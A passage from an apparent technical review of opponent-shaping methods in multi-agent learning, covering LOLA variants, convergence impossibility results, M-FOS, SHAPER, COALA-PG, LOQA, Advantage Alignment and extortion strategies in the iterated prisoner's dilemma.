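and likewise for player 2. Order 0 is naive learning. If the updates and their gradients settle down as n grows, the limit describes two agents with correct beliefs about each other. But they may not settle. In Tandem at α = 1, order n prescribes the update 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), whose first part doubles with every order.

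Willi and colleagues therefore skip the recursion and look directly for a pair of update functions f₁ and f₂ that satisfy

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Here f₂ depends on θ₁, and player 1's gradient accounts for this dependence. Each player's update is then a correct response to the update the other actually makes. COLA (Consistent LOLA) represents f₁ and f₂ with neural networks. It samples many parameter values, measures the difference between the two sides of each equation, and trains the networks to reduce it. The agents then learn to play using the updates that the trained networks output. The method requires both players' losses and parameters.

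Consistent agents are arrogant too. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates need not preserve stable fixed points, and that in Tandem no linear solution of the consistency equations preserves more than one of them. The solution that higher-order LOLA approaches for small α settles where (x + y)² − (x + y) = 2α, so each player loses 2α more than in a naive pair. At α = 0.1 the extra loss is 0.2, less than half of LOLA's 0.444. Correct beliefs about the partner's update reduce the loss but don't remove it, because a partner that shapes still responds to pressure, and each player still gains by applying some.

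Consistency does improve convergence with large steps. Willi and colleagues proved that in the game with losses xy and −xy, LOLA and SOS diverge whenever α is above 1, while any linear consistent solution converges for every α, and faster as α grows. In Tandem, the higher-order recursion converges only for α below 3/8. Their measurements agree with this limit. At α = 0.3, the mismatch between the two sides of the equations fell from 2.61 for LOLA to 0.66 at sixth order, but at α = 0.5 it stayed above 12. COLA's mismatch was close to zero at both values.

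In the experiments, large assumed steps also led to better outcomes. In Hutter's bargaining game over $10, every method ended in the unfair split when the steps were small, and only COLA consistently reached the fair split when they were large. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with any of the methods defected at an assumed step size of α = 0.03. At α = 1, COLA agents played a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the best total payoff, although the mismatch in COLA's equations was about 1, so the agents were only roughly consistent. In Chicken, SOS and standard LOLA agents crashed, while COLA agents swerved. COLA's solutions aren't unique in theory, though separate training runs found similar ones.

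Willi and colleagues also showed that competitive gradient descent, a method Schäfer and Anandkumar proposed in 2019, gives the limit of higher-order LookAhead in a single formula. Schäfer and Anandkumar had believed that it gave the limit of higher-order LOLA. Because the limit is that of LookAhead, the method does no shaping, and it defects in the repeated dilemma.

### Parameters and policies

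The outcome of LOLA also depends on how a program stores the policies. In the previous section's example, player 1 returns a cooperative move with probability r and a naive partner cooperates with probability y. Starting from r = y = 1/2, the LOLA agent learned to reciprocate more only if it assumed a partner step size η above 1/6. If the partner's program instead stores a number z, with y = 2z, a gradient step in z changes y four times as much as a step in y with the same η, so the threshold drops to 1/24. At η = 0.1, the LOLA agent would now learn to reciprocate more instead of less, although the game and both starting policies are the same.

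Changing how a policy is parameterized mostly affects the speed of learning for a naive learner facing a fixed opponent. For LOLA, it changes the balance between the agent's immediate interest and its interest in shaping its opponent's learning. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the five numbers of a memory-one policy by an invertible matrix. This left the set of available policies unchanged, but LOLA went from always finding tit-for-tat to never finding it.

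Their remedy is called proximal LOLA, or POLA. A gradient step can be seen as a compromise between lowering a linear approximation of the loss and staying close to the old parameters. POLA makes the same compromise with the true loss, and measures closeness by how differently the old and new policies behave. For any candidate policy a, player 1 first predicts the opponent's reply:

b(a) = the b that minimises L₂(a, b) + β₂ D(θ₂, b).

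It then chooses

new θ₁ = the a that minimises L₁(a, b(a)) + β₁ D(θ₁, a).

D is a divergence between the action probabilities of two policies, and the weights β₁ and β₂ control how far each player moves. Shaping enters through b(a), because player 1 accounts for how its choice changes the reply. LOLA is the special case that uses linear approximations of the losses and measures distance between parameters.

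Zhao and colleagues prove that POLA gives the same new policy for any parameters that represent the same old policies, provided that each minimum is unique. It is enough for the best policy to be unique, because every term being minimised depends only on the policies. The result can therefore apply to ordinary neural networks, in which many sets of weights produce identical behaviour, although the condition as stated excludes them. This invariance is useful when player 1 has to model its opponent from observed actions, because any model that predicts the behaviour will do. Invariance doesn't guarantee that learning converges, and POLA agents still misjudge each other, since each expects an opponent that doesn't shape.

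Exact minimisation is usually impractical, so the working versions take many gradient steps towards each minimum and are only roughly invariant. Even so, the version for memory-one policies found tit-for-tat whether the policy was a neural network or a set of separately stored numbers, and it kept most of its success after the matrix transformation. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* independently reproduced the published results for this version and matched the original code to within 10⁻⁹. With recurrent networks that received the whole history of the repeated dilemma, POLA agents cooperated almost all the time over ten runs and mostly defected against an opponent that always defected. In the Coin Game they came close to the maximum cooperative score, and did only slightly worse when they had to model the opponent from its actions. Each update usually requires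 many simulated games, which makes the method computationally demanding.

### Why no rule can always converge

*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no reasonable update can combine all these advantages and converge from every starting point. The conditions for being reasonable are weak. The update must stop only at fixed points, because anywhere else some player could still lower its loss by following its gradient. It must also almost never end up at a strict maximum, which is a fixed point where uᵀHu < 0 for every direction u and is therefore the worst nearby choice for each player.

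These games have smooth losses that grow without bound as the parameters do, and H is invertible at every fixed point. A single learner minimizing a loss with these properties always converges if its gradient steps are small enough. But Letcher constructed a two-player game with the same properties whose only fixed point is a strict maximum. In that game, any learning rule must violate one of the two conditions, send both losses to infinity, or keep moving forever.

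A simpler zero-sum game shows where the endless movement comes from. Player 1's loss is

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

and player 2's is −L₁. The term −x²/2 drives x away from zero, and x⁴/4 stops it from going far. Player 2's loss has the same shape in y. Meanwhile, xy appears with opposite signs in the two losses and keeps turning the players round, as it did in the outward spiral. Letcher proved that naive learners, LookAhead, LOLA and SOS all almost surely circle in this game if their steps are small. This is compatible with the theorem about SOS, because the game has no stable fixed point for SOS to find.

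Even when a game has a stable fixed point, a learning rule may rarely reach it. For any reasonable rule and any fixed distribution of starting values, Letcher showed how to build a game with a single, stable fixed point that the rule misses with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A learner with one loss can check its progress because the loss falls at every step. Letcher's games show that no comparable measure exists for reasonable rules whose parameters stay bounded.

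Part of the problem is that each player minimises only its own loss. In Letcher's first game, the interaction terms cancel when the two losses are added, leaving a total of x⁶/6 − x²/2 + y⁶/6 − y²/2. If both players minimised this total, they would settle where x and y are each 1 or −1, with a lower total loss than at the fixed point. But a rule that led them there would fail the first condition, because at x = y = 1, for example, player 1 could still lower its own loss by reducing x. Whether a rule can secure high welfare without giving any player a reason to abandon it is a separate question, with its own impossibility result. Letcher leaves open whether games like this one arise in practical multi-agent learning.

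### Guarantees for special games, and learning under noise

To guarantee convergence, researchers have to restrict the class of games. One restriction is co-coercivity, which requires that, for any two points, the inner product of the change in ξ and the change in position is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared change in ξ. Tandem satisfies this condition, but it excludes the game with losses xy and −xy, where ξ is a pure rotation. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) studies naive learners in co-coercive games when they have only noisy estimates of their gradients. The noise need not fade near equilibrium and may grow with the players' parameters. The paper's guarantees apply to the strategies the players end up using, whereas weaker results cover only the average of those strategies over time.

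In linear-quadratic games, another test case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions, plus noise, and costs are quadratic. With a single agent, policy gradient converges. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that policy gradient with several agents may not converge to a Nash equilibrium even when it starts near one. The review also cites a proof that natural policy gradient, which adjusts its steps for how strongly the parameters affect behaviour, converges globally in finite-horizon games.

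Some games have a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes its policy. The potential provides a measure of progress that games in general lack. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026), by Plank and Zhang, extends the idea to games with only an approximate potential. Naive gradient learners reach an exact or an approximate equilibrium, depending on how symmetric the players' interactions are.

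Learners can converge even without knowing that they have opponents. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) models firms that see only the market price and their own output. Each firm fits a price model that assumes no competitors, picks the best policy for that model, adds some random experimentation, and refits the model after ever longer periods. The model is wrong, but if the rivals follow linear rules, the fitted coefficients capture the rivals' effect on the price, so each firm computes a noisy best reply to its rivals' recent behavior.

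Chu and colleagues prove that play converges almost surely to the Nash equilibrium of the game with full information. The crucial assumption is that if all players best-respond at once, their strategies move closer to the equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion. They also assume that the state stays stable under all permitted strategies, and that a player's best policy changes only slightly when its estimates do. In simulations where the equilibrium was unstable, play oscillated indefinitely. Even when play converged, simulated firms earned less while learning than they would have in equilibrium, and when prices adjusted slowly, the total surplus of buyers and sellers fell as well. Publishing the industry's total output sped up convergence and reduced these losses.

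Noise can also push learners out of a good equilibrium. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stag Hunt in which two players who both hunt stag get 5 each, hunting hare always yields 2, and hunting stag alone yields −5. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if the partner does so at least 70% of the time. Joint stag hunting is stable, but a spell of random behaviour by one player can lower the other's probability of hunting stag below 70%, after which the gradient points towards hare.

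Ganguly and colleagues propose weakening the learning signal from stag rounds while the partner is hard to predict, and give an approximate theorem that this lowers the threshold. The evidence is weak. At the strength they use as an example, their formula lowers the threshold from 0.70 to only 0.68, but they report 0.58. They also describe the same setting as risk-averse in the theory and risk-seeking in the experiments. Their test partner played at random instead of learning.

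The 2026 guarantees all concern learners that don't try to shape one another. For the learning-aware rules, the strongest positive result is still local convergence, and the only proved result about welfare is that LOLA fails in Tandem.

| Method | Proved result | Main assumptions | Proved about welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | Converges locally to stable fixed points | Smooth losses, invertible H, small steps | Nothing |
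| LOLA | Can leave every stable fixed point | Shown in Tandem | Both players can end up worse off than naive learners |
| SOS | Converges locally to stable fixed points and avoids strict saddles | As for LookAhead | Nothing |
| Higher-order LOLA | Gives consistent updates in the limit | The updates and their gradients converge as the order rises | Nothing |
| COLA | Consistent updates can still leave stable fixed points, but converge for any α with losses xy and −xy | Equations solved exactly; linear solutions for the convergence result | Nothing |
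| POLA | Updates don't depend on how policies are stored | Exact, unique minima | Nothing |
| Any reasonable rule | Cannot converge from every start in every game | Smooth losses that grow without bound, invertible H | Nothing |
| Least squares, unaware of opponents | Converges almost surely to the Nash equilibrium | Linear-quadratic game, best replies that approach equilibrium, stable state | Nothing |

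## How can an agent shape learning over many updates without seeing inside the other agent?

A LOLA agent looks one learning step ahead, or a few with DiCE, and needs the other agent's policy, payoffs and learning rule to do so. Researchers have since found two ways to avoid differentiating through the other agent's updates. An agent can practise against learners for many of their updates and learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward in the long run. Or it can estimate how much the other agent values each action and change its own behaviour to alter those values. Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, and the results below come from the researchers who developed them.

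### M-FOS: the course of learning as a game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) proposes M-FOS, a method that places the agent in a meta-game built on top of the original game. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of the original game, such as an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma. The meta-state is the pair of policies that the players used in the last episode. The meta-action is the policy that the agent will use in the next episode, and the meta-reward is its return from that episode. Between episodes, the opponent updates its policy by whatever learning rule it has, and the agent treats this update as part of the meta-game's transition from one state to the next.

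If θ₁(t) and θ₂(t) are the policies in episode t, the agent looks for a meta-policy, a neural network that picks each θ₁(t), to maximise

V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + V₁(θ₁(2), θ₂(2)) + … + V₁(θ₁(T), θ₂(T)).

This sum is the agent's payoff in the learning game, so training M-FOS against one learning rule is a search for a best reply to that rule. The agent can accept losses in early episodes if they lead the opponent to a policy that gives the agent higher rewards later. Lu and colleagues set T at 100 in matrix games. They trained the meta-policy with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy, or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best networks found so far. Neither method requires second derivatives or a model of how the opponent learns.

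However, M-FOS sometimes does see inside the other agent. In the matrix games, it observed the opponent's policy directly, though not its payoffs or learning rule. In the Coin Game, it saw only the play from the previous episode. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes these as two versions of the meta-state, the second of which suits games where past play represents the policies well enough.

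The agent also needs a lot of practice. With PPO, it trained on batches of 4,096 matrix games. In each game, the opponent started from a random policy and learned for 100 updates. A real competitor may learn only once, so the agent would have to practise against other opponents that learn in a similar way.

The table shows the average rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with M-FOS's reward first in each pair. M-MAML is a baseline that learns a good starting policy and then follows the naive gradient.

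| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

LOLA earned −1.30 against the naive learner, which earned −1.52, even though LOLA had an exact model of how that opponent learned. Against M-FOS, the naive learner earned −2.14, less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated, then alternated between defecting and partly rewarding cooperation. The naive learner takes small gradient steps, so it was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

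Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and their main results use whichever version did better against each opponent. Their evidence that M-FOS exploits LOLA therefore comes only from the genetic algorithm version, because the PPO version and LOLA cooperated.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that takes a thousand gradient steps towards its best reply before each episode. M-FOS scored −0.71 with a strategy close to extortion. An extortioner keeps the larger share of the gains, but the other player still does best by cooperating more.

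Two M-FOS agents that train together are independent learners in the meta-game, so the problem M-FOS was meant to solve arises again there. Lu and colleagues dealt with it by pairing the agents only with naive learners at first and gradually replacing these with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs played roughly tit-for-tat and had an average reward of −1.01.

Foresight also didn't help M-FOS when its opponent committed first. In a version of Chicken where each driver scores −100 in a crash, LOLA was usually driving straight after its first update, and M-FOS swerved, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS had started from a random policy. When it could also choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

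### SHAPER: one network with two kinds of memory

In the Coin Game, M-FOS needs two networks, one to play and one to steer the player between episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues argued in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) that one network is enough if it has the right memory. They distinguish history, the agent's memory of the current episode, from context, its memory of earlier episodes. The agent uses history to return a favour or punish a defection, and context to see how the other player's policy is changing, and so how that player learns.

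SHAPER uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. A trial is a series of episodes with the same learner. The learner updates its policy after every episode, but SHAPER's parameters stay fixed until the trial ends, so within a trial SHAPER can adapt only through its memory. Without memory, its policy would stay fixed throughout a trial, and in a game like rock-paper-scissors the learner would soon find a way to beat anything except random play.

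Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, which try many random changes to a network's parameters and move towards those that earn the most reward over a whole trial. SHAPER needs only its own observations and rewards, but it too has to be trained against many learners.

The table gives the rewards of each method and its naive partner. The Good Shepherd is a similar method whose agent has no memory beyond what the current state of the game shows. In the grid dilemma, players gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and each player's mix of tokens sets that player's probability of cooperating when they meet. Rewards are per round in the first two games and per episode in the others.

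| Method | Repeated dilemma | Matching pennies | Grid dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.4, 21.5 | 4.6, −3.4 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.5, 23.9 | 3.1, 2.3 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.2, 24.4 | 5.4, −4.2 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.6, 5.6 | 0.5, 0.3 |

In the repeated dilemma, SHAPER's partner cooperated almost constantly while SHAPER defected, nearly the worst possible outcome for the partner. In the grid dilemma, both players earned about four times as much as two naive learners did, partly because SHAPER cleared the grid of defect tokens early in the trial. This left its partner with mostly cooperate tokens to gather, and the partner learned to use them. The training method also affected earnings in this game, where M-FOS earned 15.5 with evolution strategies but only 7.4 with PPO.

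The Coin Game results cast doubt on the game as a test of shaping. The Good Shepherd achieved the highest score for itself without any memory, which shouldn't be possible if shaping in this game required an agent to remember defections. Khan and colleagues found that the current position often shows what just happened. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly went for the same coin. They also found that a practised agent could take every coin before a beginner reached one, which stopped the beginner from learning anything. A high score against a beginner may therefore reflect skill at collecting coins more than shaping.

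One experiment tested the value of context by having SHAPER's partner in the dilemma stop learning after two episodes. SHAPER detected and exploited the fixed policy, earning −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. In matching pennies, erasing the memory between episodes removed all of SHAPER's advantage when episodes lasted two rounds and none of it when they lasted 100. A long episode apparently provides enough information about the other learner without memory of earlier episodes.

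SHAPER trained only with naive partners and did not always do well with other kinds. In the grid dilemma, two SHAPER agents earned 16.5 each and two M-FOS agents earned 16.3 each, but SHAPER paired with M-FOS earned 7.3 and 5.1, respectively. SHAPER also depends on a recurrent network's running memory. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replaced that memory with a written summary of past play so that language models could use the method.

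### COALA-PG: credit across parallel games

Evolution strategies don't use information about which of an agent's many actions led to a good result. A policy gradient can use it, but is hard to compute correctly because of how other agents learn. A naive learner normally plays a batch of B games in parallel and updates its policy once on all of them. One action by the shaping agent changes only about 1/B of the data used for that update, but the update then affects play in all B games.

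Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a rule called COALA-PG that accounts for this. Like SHAPER, the agent is one network that remembers earlier episodes. Its objective is its total reward over all episodes, averaged over the B games. For every action in every game, COALA-PG computes the gradient of the action's log-probability, multiplies it by the weight

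(1/B) × (reward in the rest of this episode, in this game only + reward in all later episodes, in all B games),

and adds up the results.

Suppose there are 100 games (B = 100) and cooperating loses the agent 1 point now. The partner's next update makes the partner slightly more cooperative, which later earns the agent an extra 0.02 points in each game. COALA-PG gives the action a weight of (−1 + 100 × 0.02)/100 = +0.01 and makes it more likely. A rule that treats each game separately would give it a weight of −1 + 0.02 = −0.98 and make it less likely. Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS, when trained by policy gradient, also puts too much weight on the current episode.

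COALA-PG's gradient estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, because the method treats the B games and the partner's learning rule as a single environment. The standard policy gradient theorem then applies, so COALA-PG multiplies each action's log-probability gradient by all the reward that follows, except the other games' rewards in the current episode. The action cannot affect those rewards because the partner has not yet updated.

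COALA-PG needs no higher derivatives because it observes the effects of the partner's update in its later rewards and differentiates only its own policy. Similarly, a program that learns to play a video game doesn't have to differentiate through the game's code, because it observes the consequences of its actions in its score. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the DiCE version of LOLA is a special case, so their rule can also estimate LOLA's update without second derivatives.

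The experiments compared training rules in the repeated dilemma, using the same recurrent network and five runs for each rule. Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners first got them to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the trial. When the training partners included both naive learners and other COALA-PG agents, the COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, although they were not told which kind of partner they faced. With the M-FOS rule, or with a policy gradient that ignored the batch, the whole group defected. However, COALA-PG agents that trained directly against M-FOS agents got them to cooperate.

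The second test was a simplified two-player version of Clean Up, a game in which apples grow faster when the river is clean. Players earn rewards only for picking apples, so each benefits when the other does the cleaning. Either player can also "zap" the other, which freezes it temporarily. COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the alternatives. Naive agents did more of the cleaning and zapped less when paired with COALA-PG agents, yet they also earned more than when paired with agents trained by the other methods. Pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly.

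COALA-PG doesn't need access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule, but it must train with partners that learn during the trial. Some of these partners must be naive learners, because groups made up only of learning-aware agents failed to cooperate. In Clean Up, naive agents learned too slowly from scratch to be useful, so Meulemans and colleagues handled them differently.

### LOQA: shaping what the other player values

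Training over whole courses of learning takes a lot of compute, and a meta-policy that takes policies as input and outputs new ones is harder to learn when those policies have more parameters. Meta-value learning (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) keeps the meta-game without training a meta-policy. The agent learns to predict the long-run value of any pair of policies, then changes its own policy in the direction that raises the predicted value.

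Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, dropped the meta-game altogether. Their agent needs no model of the other player's updates, only an assumption about how it chooses actions. Let Q₂(s, b) be the return that player 2 can expect after taking action b in state s. LOQA assumes that player 2 chooses by a softmax over these values:

probability of b in state s = exp Q₂(s, b) / (sum of exp Q₂(s, b′) over all actions b′).

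Player 2 thus favours actions with higher values but sometimes takes others. With two actions, a player that values defection 1 point above cooperation cooperates 27% of the time. If it comes to value cooperation 1 point above defection, it cooperates 73% of the time.

Q₂ depends on how player 1 will respond, so player 1 can change it. If player 1 defects more often after player 2 defects, defecting becomes less valuable to player 2, which should then do it less. LOQA adds this effect to the ordinary policy gradient as a second term:

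gradient = average of the sum over t of A₁(t) · ∇₁[log π₁(aₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ)].

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions at step t, π₁ is player 1's policy, and π̂₂ is the softmax estimate of player 2's policy. A₁(t) is player 1's advantage, which is how much its expected return after those actions exceeds its expected return before them. When player 2's action benefits player 1, the second term changes player 1's policy to make that action more valuable to player 2.

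LOQA can estimate this from the same games it plays for ordinary learning. It needs player 2's rewards, which M-FOS and SHAPER don't need, and either player 2's action values or an estimate of them. Aghajohari and colleagues trained each agent against itself and stored earlier versions of itself.

On a 3 × 3 Coin Game, LOQA agents earned 0.3 per step with each other, close to the 0.35 of two unconditional cooperators. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost 0.05 per step, while agents trained with POLA, the version of LOLA that doesn't depend on how policies are parameterized, lost 0.03. LOQA trained in two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA.

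On larger boards a player needs several moves to retaliate, so players seldom discover reciprocity through random exploration. Each method had three runs per board size. Every LOQA run met the strictest of three standards on boards up to 6 × 6, and one of the three fell short at 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met that standard on any board larger than 3 × 3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because Aghajohari and colleagues set the strictest standard with LOQA's high scores on large boards in mind and didn't retune the older methods for those boards.

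LOQA can't be expected to shape a player that doesn't choose actions roughly according to their value, and it handles only games with a fixed list of actions. Another problem arose in the repeated dilemma once both agents always cooperated. Their games no longer contained any defections to learn from, and the agents became less likely to retaliate.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA's extra term until it contained only advantages. They ignore the sum in the softmax's denominator, so the gradient of log π̂₂ becomes β∇₁Q₂, where β measures how strongly player 2 responds to differences in value. Player 1 affects Q₂ through its later actions, and the policy gradient theorem expresses this effect as player 2's later advantages multiplied by the log-probability gradients of those actions. Each of player 1's advantages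 is then paired with every later advantage of player 2. Collecting the pairs by the time of player 1's later action gives a modified advantage, which for player i among any number of players is

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Σⱼ [ (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)) · Aⱼ(t) ],

where j runs over the other players and k over the steps before t. The inner sum measures how well things have recently gone for player i, and Aⱼ(t) measures how good the current actions are for player j. An ordinary policy-gradient program can use Aᵢ* in place of Aᵢ and needs no other change.

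The sign of the product determines whether the extra term makes player i's current action more or less likely. The names come from tests in which Duque and colleagues switched off one case at a time.

| Player i's past advantages | Player j's current advantage | Effect on player i's action | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative | Return a favour |
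| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic | Avoid harming a partner after good treatment |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful | Withhold a benefit after bad treatment |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful | Punish bad treatment |

For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for player i and +1 for player j. If player i's past advantages sum to +1, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4, so player i learns to cooperate in such situations. If they sum to −1, the modified advantage is −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, and player i learns to defect. These responses resemble tit-for-tat, which is roughly what the agents learned in the repeated dilemma.

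The method also preserves every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Duque and colleagues state that it preserves all Nash equilibria, because each action played at equilibrium has an advantage of zero. But their proof averages a player's advantage over the others' actions, while the update uses the advantage of the particular actions that everyone took, so the proof doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise.

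The two can differ in Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, at the equilibrium where both drivers swerve half the time in every round and receive an average payoff of 2. After a round in which both swerved and got 3, player 1's past advantage is 3 − 2 = 1. If player 1 swerves again, player 2 can expect 3.5, an advantage of 1.5. The product of the two advantages is positive, so a player 1 that remembers the last round becomes more likely to swerve after such rounds, and play leaves the equilibrium. The theorem does apply to permanent defection in the dilemma, because neither player randomises, but it guarantees nothing about welfare.

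The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven players eat apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. Following a contest's rules, Duque and colleagues reported the best of ten training runs, so the score is weak evidence of how a typical run performs.

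The result also depended on β. At 0.5, agents in most runs ate as fast as they could. At 1, each agent guarded a bush and zapped intruders, which gave the winning score. At 2, the agents left enough apples for more to grow back and earned the most as a group, but greedy players could exploit them.

In another test, a bargaining game, PPO agents demanded as much as possible of everything, while Advantage Alignment agents learned to leave each other the items the other valued more. Training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues kept the best version from each run instead of the last. They also made the players' valuations public, because Advantage Alignment uses the other players' rewards to estimate their advantages and would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. The method needs little compute, with training on one graphics processor taking 30 minutes for the Coin Game and 24 hours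 for Commons Harvest.

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors facing climate risk. At the simulator's default settings, selfish behaviour cost the group almost nothing, so they created a dilemma by making spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than the PPO agents, including those with an added reward for sustainable investment.

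### Shaping beliefs

The belief-based method of Sane and colleagues works on a shorter timescale, within a single game with hidden roles. If an observer thinks two roles are equally likely, then sees an action that the first role takes 80% of the time and the second takes 40%, the observer raises the probability of the first role to two thirds. An agent in the first role can hide this by taking that action less often, or reveal it by taking the action more often.

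The agent looks several such updates ahead and estimates how much the resulting beliefs would benefit it. Whether it conceals or reveals its role therefore depends on the game's rewards, whereas an earlier method added a fixed bonus for deception. Sane and colleagues report better results than PPO and that earlier method, with the largest gains in games where a player has both allies and enemies. A belief over a few roles takes far fewer numbers to represent than a policy, so the agent can track several observers at once. But it must estimate what each observer sees, and errors in those estimates carry through every simulated update, which limits how far ahead it can usefully look.

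## Why does mutual shaping lead to cooperation and not exploitation?

A shaping agent maximises its own return, and against a naive learner it usually does so by exploitation. In the repeated dilemma, M-FOS and SHAPER both left naive partners with less than they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting, and all the shaping methods that Khan and colleagues tried in that game ended up close to extortion. Yet pairs of LOLA agents mostly cooperate, and so do pairs of M-FOS or COALA-PG agents that have also trained with naive learners. It isn't obvious why agents that exploit naive learners should cooperate with each other.

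Meulemans and colleagues argue that cooperation develops from exploitation. Agents learn extortion by playing with naive learners, and when two extortioners keep learning against each other, each makes cooperation more rewarding for the other.

### How extortion works

Most of the experiments below use the same dilemma with 2 added to every payoff, so that each payoff is the gain over mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each player 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

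Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player with a memory-one policy can dictate how the two players' gains compare, whatever the other player does. If s₁ and s₂ are the long-run average payoffs and P is the payoff from mutual defection, player 1 can enforce

s₁ − P = χ (s₂ − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

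Press and Dyson derived this with determinants, but simple bookkeeping also gives it. Over a long game, player 1's probability of cooperating in the next round must average out to the share of rounds in which it cooperates. So take that probability after each round, and subtract 1 if player 1 has just cooperated. The result averages zero over the game. Player 1 now chooses its policy so that after every kind of round this result equals

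φ [(own payoff − P) − χ (other's payoff − P)],

where φ is a small positive number. The bracket must then average zero too, which is the equation above. In the dilemma with the shifted payoffs, the policy looks like this:

| Last round (player 1's move first) | Payoffs | Probability of cooperating next | With χ = 3, φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1, 1 | 1 − φ(χ − 1) | 5/7 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1, 2 | 1 − φ(2χ + 1) | 0 |
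| Defect, cooperate | 2, −1 | φ(χ + 2) | 5/7 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner in the last column cooperates five times in seven after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 3/7 per round, while the extortioner earns 9/7, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. If the partner cooperates only half the time, both payoffs are halved. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, even though it gets only a quarter of the total gain.

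Setting χ to 1 and φ to 1/3 gives tit-for-tat, the fair member of the family. As χ grows, the partner's gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero, so it has less reason to cooperate. In the earlier example, the LOLA agent that learned to return cooperation with probability 0.75 was an extortioner with χ = 2.5.

Press and Dyson also checked whether a learner would give in. They fixed player 1's policy at χ = 5 and let player 2 take small steps that raised its own payoff. Player 2's path depends on how easily each of its probabilities can change, so they showed ten versions. All ten ended in full cooperation, as did a much larger number of others they tried, though they had no proof that this always happens.

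A partner that expects the extortioner to react can also refuse to cooperate, at a loss to both players, hoping for a better share. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. Refusal is useless if the extortioner has fixed its policy.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues tested their account with memory-one policies and exact gradients. Their learning-aware agent keeps one policy for a whole trial while its naive partner takes a series of gradient steps, then adjusts the policy to raise its total return over such trials. Agents that trained only with naive learners learned to extort them, even when the agents had started out always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula fit the policies from 64 runs well but did not fit random policies.

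If an agent always defects, only one of its five cooperation probabilities has a gradient that would raise it from zero, which is the probability of cooperating after the agent has defected and its partner has cooperated. Raising this probability gives a naive partner some reward for cooperating, so the partner learns to cooperate more often. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium in a population that includes naive learners.

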